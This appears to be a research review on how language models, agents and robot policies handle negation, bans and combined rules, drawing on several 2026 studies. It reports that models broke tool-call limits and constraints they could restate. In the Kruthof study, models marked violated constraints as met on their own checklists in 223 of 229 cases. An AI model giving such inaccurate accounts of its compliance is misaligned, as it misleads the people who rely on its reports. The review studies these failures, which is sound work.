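Large language models do much better on simple exclusions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 of them on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each. The 36 kinds of rules included writing exactly three paragraphs and leaving out a certain word, and a program checked whether the models followed each rule.

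| Rule | How often models kept it |
|---|---|
| Do not use a certain word | 89.7% |
| Do not use digits | 83.4% |
| Include certain words | 80.1% |
| All 36 kinds of rule, on average | 42.8% |

These figures need a baseline too, because many essays would contain neither the banned word nor any digits even if the writer had never seen the rule. A model that ignored these bans would therefore often pass. A robot that ignores "except the knife" would not often pass by chance when the knife is the only object the instruction names.

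A better test comes from 444 tasks in which Vasileva deliberately combined incompatible rules. When a ban on digits conflicted with a rule that required numbers with a certain sum, models obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never met the requirement, so the ban changed what they wrote. But when a ban on the letter "e" conflicted with a rule to include a word such as "telephone", they included the word in 73% of cases and never obeyed the ban. All 15 models showed the same pattern.

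The form of a ban affects how hard it is to follow. Bans on a word and bans on a letter use the same "not", but a writer can avoid a word with one decision, while avoiding a letter affects nearly every word. Models followed letter bans only about half the time, and 70.6% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text.

A ban in a coding task can be harder for a model to follow, because it can forbid something the model would normally use. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, compared such rules with ordinary ones in 247 programming runs with six rules each. Models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the ones that Tang expected to conflict with their usual coding choices.

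Two rules about styling web pages caused most of the failures. One required CSS Modules, which keep styling in a separate file, and models broke it in 17 of 21 runs. The other prohibited inline styles, which put styling next to the content, and models broke it in 19 of 21. Both rules failed because models kept writing inline styles, even though only the second rule is negated, which suggests that the failures came from habit rather than from trouble with the word "not".

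Tang then tested eight more bans with one model, Claude Opus, in nine runs each. The model obeyed seven of them in every run, including one on f-strings, a very common way of inserting values into text in Python. It broke the eighth ban, on the library urllib, in all nine runs. It replaced the part of urllib that fetches web pages but still used another part to split up web addresses. The model may have taken the ban to cover only the fetching.

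Tang's results are fairly weak evidence. He corrected the scoring program twice, which reduced the failures from 73 to 47. He also attributes five of the remaining failures to two conflicting rules, one requiring CSS Modules, which need a separate file, and another allowing only one file. But seven bans held in all 63 checks, which makes it hard to argue that language models generally overlook "not".

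### Keeping many rules at once

Accuracy falls quickly when "and" joins several rules. In Vasileva's test, models followed a single rule 72.0% of the time on average. Each additional rule multiplied the share of rules followed by about 0.922, so with eight rules it was about 41%. Only 5.7% of the texts followed all eight.

A model can be good at following each rule and still often fail this test. If it keeps each rule 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it keeps all eight in only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its texts. This calculation doesn't work with the average across models. It would give 0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%, because some models are much better than others and account for most of the complete successes.

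| Model | Single rules kept | Texts with every rule kept | Number of rules at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test, could handle five rules more than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models could not do this with three. These results are averages over all 36 kinds of rule, so a list of only simple bans would probably be much easier.

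Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate and that rules rarely interfere with each other. For each model, she measured whether it was more likely to break one rule when it broke another, and the average correlation was only 0.067. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same thing. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number.

This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its two percentages could be equal only if it nearly always kept either all the rules in a text or none of them. It also left out the markers around its final answer in about a quarter of its responses, so the program checked the whole response in those cases. Some of its failures may therefore come from how it formatted its answers. The same applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left out the markers more than half the time.

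Asking models to plan first did not raise the number of rules they could handle, but giving them five attempts raised it by one or two. Extra attempts would be unlikely to help if the models had misunderstood "and" itself. The improvement is consistent with models understanding all the rules but often breaking at least one.

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination in tasks where models use software tools. Each of its 200 tasks has about seven kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the number of tool calls, a required order, or a format for the answer. A program checks every step and reports any broken rule to the model. Each of nine models attempted every task three times. The table gives results with extended reasoning switched on.

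| Model | Solved with no violation | Solved, counting corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.17% | 24.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.83% | 34.17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 18.00% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.17% | 11.83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.67% | 21.33% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 was better at correcting its mistakes after feedback. Extended reasoning helped most models, but Claude scored slightly higher without it.

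These low scores are weak evidence of how well models handle "not". Models most often broke limits on the number of tool calls and requirements for the content of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that models exceed the limits because their training rewards them for finishing a task by trial and error. The main results also lack scores for the same tasks without constraints, so some failures may come from the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

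### Repeating a rule while breaking it

A model may also break a rule that it can repeat. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured this in conversations about research proposals. Kruthof wrote 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints and three to five banned moves. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design and add components.

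After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that its answer could not influence the proposal. The brief was still in the conversation, so the model only had to find and repeat the rules. Whenever the length limit did not cut the answer off, the model repeated at least 80% of the rules correctly. A second language model then judged whether the final proposal met every constraint.

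The table gives the share of conversations in which a model could restate the rules but broke at least one. Each model had 74 to 76 conversations, and two judges scored them.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
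| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges agree that GPT-5.4 did best, but their scores differ so much that no single percentage is reliable. The measure is also strict, since a proposal fails if it merely stretches one constraint. Under the Claude judge, 91.1% of the failures were of this mild kind, and models failed to meet 2.6% to 15.2% of individual constraints.

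Human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn, so the effect of pressure is real, even though the exact rates depend on the judge. But pressure doesn't cause all of the failures. When Kruthof had the Claude judge score Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turn by turn, 42.1% of its proposals already departed from a constraint after the first turn, and 78.9% did after the second.

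Reminding the models of the brief during the conversation helped some of them. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama-3.3-70B's barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.1%. Kruthof's prompts also asked the models for a checklist of the constraints. In 229 cases, the checklist included a constraint that the proposal had departed from. The model marked that constraint as met in 223 of these cases and never flagged a problem.

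A correct restatement is therefore poor evidence for an internal goal algebra. A robot might explain "anything but the knife" correctly and still hand over the knife. The robot experiments don't test whether π0.5 can explain its instructions, so they can't show whether it misreads the exclusion or understands it but fails to act on it.

Prohibitions were again among the easier rules to follow. Across the five commercial models, proposals failed to meet 2.5% of the prohibitions but 19.8% of the limits on resources such as money or time. However, a language model had sorted the constraints into these types. Each request for another component uses more of a budget, but a proposal can be expanded in many ways without using a forbidden method.

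## What the insides of the networks show about goals and operators

When an agent follows goal formulas that it never saw in training, one explanation is that it learned goals and operators as separate parts that it can combine. That conclusion follows only if no other explanation fits the behaviour equally well. Some researchers, such as León and colleagues, make a version of this inference. They test for an "algebraic capacity", an idea from cognitive science, by how an agent behaves with reliable and deceptive instructions, and they claim only a degree of it.

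### Other explanations for correct behaviour

Some of the most successful agents have no internal algebra. In the Boolean Task Algebra, the agent can follow any formula over its goals, but its network never receives "not" as input. More behavioural tests wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would pass them, so a researcher has to check the network's inputs.

Shortcuts in the scene are easier to rule out. A tester can keep the scene and change the instruction, as León and colleagues did.

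Memorised answers are a more serious problem because a network can store them and score very well. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and checked whether language models changed their answers. On one set of factual questions, Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT changed 58% of the answers it had originally got right. After standard fine-tuning on negated questions, it changed 97%.

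By that score the model had learned "not", but within each category of answer, such as cities or sports, about 92% of its answers were now the same. This is like answering "Paris" to every question about cities that contains a "not", which works unless Paris is the answer to avoid. When the model's most common answer was the one it had to avoid, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before the fine-tuning.

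### What an algebra predicts

An agent with an internal algebra should differ from one with memorised sets in three situations:

| Situation | Internal algebra | Memorised sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" applies to a goal the agent has never seen negated | Leaves that goal out | Has no set to use |
| Two formulas name the same goal set | Acts the same on both | May act differently |
| A researcher disables "not" inside the network | Treats every "not x" as "x" | Loses some phrases and keeps others |

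Hill and colleagues tested "not" on new goals in their 3D room, where accuracy on new words reached only 78%. León and colleagues did the same in their grids, where success depended on the network's design and on when training stopped.

Equivalent formulas make a stricter test. In the six-object game, "not (blue or square)" and "not blue and not square" are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, and both leave the beige circle and the purple circle. Similarly, "not not blue" should have the same effect as "blue", and "square and blue" the same effect as "blue and square". The tester should compare the agent's movements as well as its successes, because an agent can succeed on two equivalent formulas while treating them as different goals. For example, from the same starting position, it might walk to the beige circle for one formula and to the purple circle for the other.

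Only a network that receives the formula as written can fail this test. In Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's lookup method, equivalent formulas produce the same list of goals before the agent uses any learned values. StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, does something similar for the Boolean conditions in its tasks. Its code first reduces each condition to its shortest formula, so "not (a or b)" and "not a and not b" reach the network in the same form. The order of the parts doesn't matter either, because the network adds them up.

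StructLTL's network has its own learned transformation for "not", but applies it only to single propositions. Its training doesn't require that applying the transformation twice gives back the original. The rebuilt formulas never contain a double negation, so the agent's success can't show whether this happens.

Langedijk and colleagues' Transformer did receive formulas as written, and its failures when "not" came before an unfamiliar operator nearly amount to failing this test.

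### How broad success would have to be

A defender of the behavioural argument can reply that no agent could memorise enough answers to succeed on a wide range of formulas. Twenty goals give more than a million possible goal sets. An agent that acts correctly on a random sample of formulas can have practised only a small fraction of those sets, so it must work out the rest from their parts. Teachers similarly conclude that a pupil knows how to multiply after seeing enough correct answers.

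This is a good argument against a stored answer for every formula. It has no force against a formula processor outside the network, which handles a million sets as easily as four. It also needs a particular kind of breadth, because a high average over many formulas can come from easy cases. A convincing test would need at least the following:

- The network receives the formula as written.
- "Not" applies to goals that the agent has never seen negated, with a separate score for each goal.
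- Some formulas put "not" in front of a bracket or another "not", in arrangements that were missing from training.
- The scenes are arranged so that an agent that ignores any one word ends up at the wrong object.

The separate scores needn't take many trials, because an agent that guesses between two objects has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row right.

León and colleagues came fairly close to the full test, using unfamiliar objects and a control for ignored instructions. But their formal language allows "not" only on a single object, so it can't express a double negation or "not (a or b)". An agent that passed the full test would very probably have an internal algebra. The test still wouldn't show whether the agent has one "not" or several that behave alike. Researchers can find that out only by changing the network.

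### One direction for "not"

Most studies of the insides of networks use language models that answer questions and have no goal to reach in an environment. These studies can still show whether a network processes "not" in the same way when it applies to different contents.

A language model represents each word of a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it updates in every layer. It predicts the start of its answer from the list at the end of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues compared that list for matching questions with and without "not", using cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. The difference between the two lists is the change that "not" causes.

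In Gemma 3-12B-IT, these changes pointed in very similar directions across questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures. Their average cosine similarity to their mean was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the model stored every "not x" as a separate phrase, the changes could have pointed in unrelated directions.

Yoon and colleagues then subtracted the mean change from the final list of a negated question. In up to 48.6% of cases, the model returned to its original answer, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" An algebra predicts roughly this result when someone disables "not", but it occurred in only about half of the cases. The other cases may have failed because "not" also changes how the model represents other words in the question. Yoon and colleagues found that its effect travels mainly through words such as "the capital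 of", which later layers can still use.

A shared signal for "not" is only part of an operator, which must also take in the excluded item and return its complement, meaning everything else. Gemma's mechanism is cruder. When the signal is present, parts of the network that fetch the original answer become weaker, and parts that specify the kind of answer, such as a city, become stronger. Other parts promote particular answers of that kind. These promoted answers are largely the same whatever the excluded answer is, so the model doesn't reliably check that the one it favours is allowed.

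This explains why the language models repeated their original answer more often when the question was negated if they were more confident in that answer. If they computed a complement, confidence should help, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain can easily name a city that isn't. Among newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52% of the answers it had got right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40%. Some of these repeats may have a simpler cause. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may answer the question the person more likely meant.

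Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method that exaggerates the model's own response to "not". It sets a target for the score of each possible answer:

$$\text{target} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(\text{score}_{\text{negated}} - \text{score}_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose "Madrid" leads the next city by 4 points in the original question and still leads by 1 point after "not" is added. With β = 2, the target puts the other city ahead by 2 points. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the lead the target gives the other answer.

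After this training on one set of factual questions, Gemma changed 97% of its answers on that set and 85% on five other sets, up from 47%. Its answers stayed varied. The transfer to other sets suggests that the response to "not" is reusable. But when the excluded answer was the model's favourite, it still changed its answer only 40% of the time.

### Building "not gas" or suppressing "gas"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to a real operator. The study used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" to test whether models only suppress words related to "amphibian" or also build a representation of "not an amphibian".

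In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the excluded word within the first few layers. Around layer 14, the network passes a combined result to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues translated this result into the words it makes more or less likely. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". A second language model found a promoted word related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and a suppressed word related to the excluded concept in over 30%. The criterion was lenient, since one match among the top ten words in any of nine layers was enough.

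In these results, the alternative depends on what the prompt excludes, whereas Gemma's favourites did not. But the results don't show that the model computes a complement, because it could have stored familiar pairs of opposites such as "gas" and "solid". For "not in Asia", the network promoted "America", which is only one of the places outside Asia. Models may use a stored opposite where one exists and a general favourite otherwise. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it.

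Zhou and colleagues also found that a model can respond correctly to "not" and still give the wrong answer. Six models chose the right one of two answers for only 45 to 58% of negated prompts, about as often as guessing. Yet in over 95% of cases, adding "not" shifted their preference toward the right answer. A model might still complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but prefer "bird" less strongly than it would if the prompt said "can fly".

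Attention in the later layers caused part of the problem by promoting words that usually go with the excluded concept. When Zhou and colleagues stopped those layers from reading the rest of the prompt, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These results are for the best layer in each model, so they may slightly overstate the gains.

### When the forbidden word wins

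A ban on a word is closer to a goal than a negated question is, because the ban tells the model what to do. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026), an independent researcher, studied word bans in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The study used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Some prompts came from lists of idioms and a database of facts, and a language model wrote others. The model being tested had to answer each prompt in one word without using the natural answer.

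Rana measured the pressure towards each word as the probability that the model would give it without the ban. Sixteen answers to each prompt gave these results:

| Pressure | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 44% |

An operator that removed the forbidden word from the list of options would work equally well at every level. But many of these prompts have no good alternative answer. For example, no other single word names the capital of France, so the model must either disobey the ban or give a poor answer. Some violations may come from that conflict rather than from a weak "not".

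At the highest pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed, and by 0.19 when it didn't. Rana notes that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because the model fails when the word stays likely enough to be its top answer.

The same problem affects a more surprising result, that at the lowest pressure the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in failures. This reversal is nearly built into the definition, though Rana argues that it isn't. A word that starts below 0.2 can hardly become the top answer unless its probability rises. The data do show that such cases exist, in 62 of 1,004 low-pressure prompts.

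Successes and failures looked alike in the first 22 of the model's 28 layers and separated after that. To test what the later layers do, Rana ran prompts with the ban but replaced the activations at the answer position with those from a run without it. In successes, replacing them after the last layer raised the banned word's probability by 0.38, as expected, since those activations determine the answer. Replacing them two layers earlier raised it by at most 0.07, which suggests that the last two layers apply most of the suppression, using information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt.

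In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had promoted the word. But this sample isn't typical, because Rana took equal numbers of failures from each level of pressure, while 70% of all failures occurred at the highest level. At that level, the ban still lowered the probability on average.

One popular explanation is priming, the idea that naming a word makes the model more likely to produce it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain the failures. Rana added the comparison with successes in a revised version of the paper, after correcting several errors and rerunning every experiment. Better evidence for priming is that the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, although the definition of failure again accounts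 for some of that difference.

In another 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the probability, but not enough. Yoon and colleagues found similarly weak suppression in Gemma. When they doubled the changes that "not" caused in selected neurons, the model stopped repeating its original answer in about 41% of the failed cases. In those cases, "not" had affected the network, but too weakly to change the answer.

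### Changing "not" inside a robot

In a robot, "not" also has to affect movement. Li and colleagues traced how instructions shape movement in a vision-language-action model. They compared the movements the model planned for an acceptable instruction, such as "pick up the green drink", with those for the excluded one, "pick up the red drink". Then they blocked different connections inside the network.

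When the part of the network that plans movements could no longer read the instruction directly, the plans for the two instructions stayed almost as different as before. The difference nearly disappeared when the image representation could no longer draw on the instruction. The words therefore affect the plan mainly by changing what the network takes from the image. Both instructions were affirmative, so the test shows how "red" and "green" influence the plan but doesn't show where in the network the information from "not" is lost.

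NegaAlign, the fix that Li and colleagues designed, adds small trainable layers along this route and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Each layer compresses the instruction into 256 numbers, of which 224 represent its content and 32 its polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. The layer then changes the representation h of each word:

$$\tilde h = h + g\,\Delta h$$

The change Δh comes mainly from the content. For "the drink that is not red", training steers it towards the content of "the drink that is green". The gate g comes from the polarity, and training pushes it towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for affirmative ones, so affirmative instructions pass through almost unchanged.

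A second part of the training, visual alignment, works on the image. It makes the network represent the relevant parts of the scene under "not red" as it would under "green". Li and colleagues removed or changed each component in turn, with these success rates in percent for π0.5:

| Version | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Without NegaAlign | 92.77 | 2.60 |
| Full NegaAlign | 92.51 | 88.45 |
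| No visual alignment | 91.27 | 21.35 |
| Simpler layers without a gate | 40.52 | 86.65 |
| Layers placed early in the network | 92.26 | 85.10 |
| Layers placed late in the network | 91.92 | 62.20 |

Without visual alignment, training still changed how the network represented the sentence, but the robot usually did the wrong thing. This fits the blocking experiment, and it means that finding a correct "not" in the text representation isn't enough to conclude that the robot will act on it.

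Without the gate, the robot followed negated instructions well but scored only 40.52% on affirmative ones, close to the 43% that a robot with perfect movements would get by choosing blindly. The layers had probably changed "red" as well as "not red". This version also lacked the separation of content and polarity, so the result doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

On the physical arm, the full version succeeded in 222 of 250 negated trials, up from 31. It still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when someone asked for it, so it doesn't simply avoid certain objects.

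NegaAlign's gate is a separate, reusable signal for "not", but Li and colleagues built it in, and it does only part of what an operator does. Each layer has one gate for the whole sentence, so it can't mark which words the "not" applies to. The gate learned only to separate affirmative from negated sentences, which wouldn't teach it that two negations cancel out.

The other part, finding what remains after the exclusion, came from 13 handwritten examples, each pairing a negated instruction with its acceptable alternatives and the excluded action. The simulated test used the same 13 instructions, so the layers could have memorised the answers, like the robots trained on negated demonstrations. Li and colleagues say they aim to adapt a robot to a given set of negated instructions, and the results support that much. One way to test for a general "not" would be to train the robot on "any food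 except the chips" and save "any food except the fries" for the test. Training NegaAlign on π0.5 took 4.6 hours, so the experiment would be quick to run.
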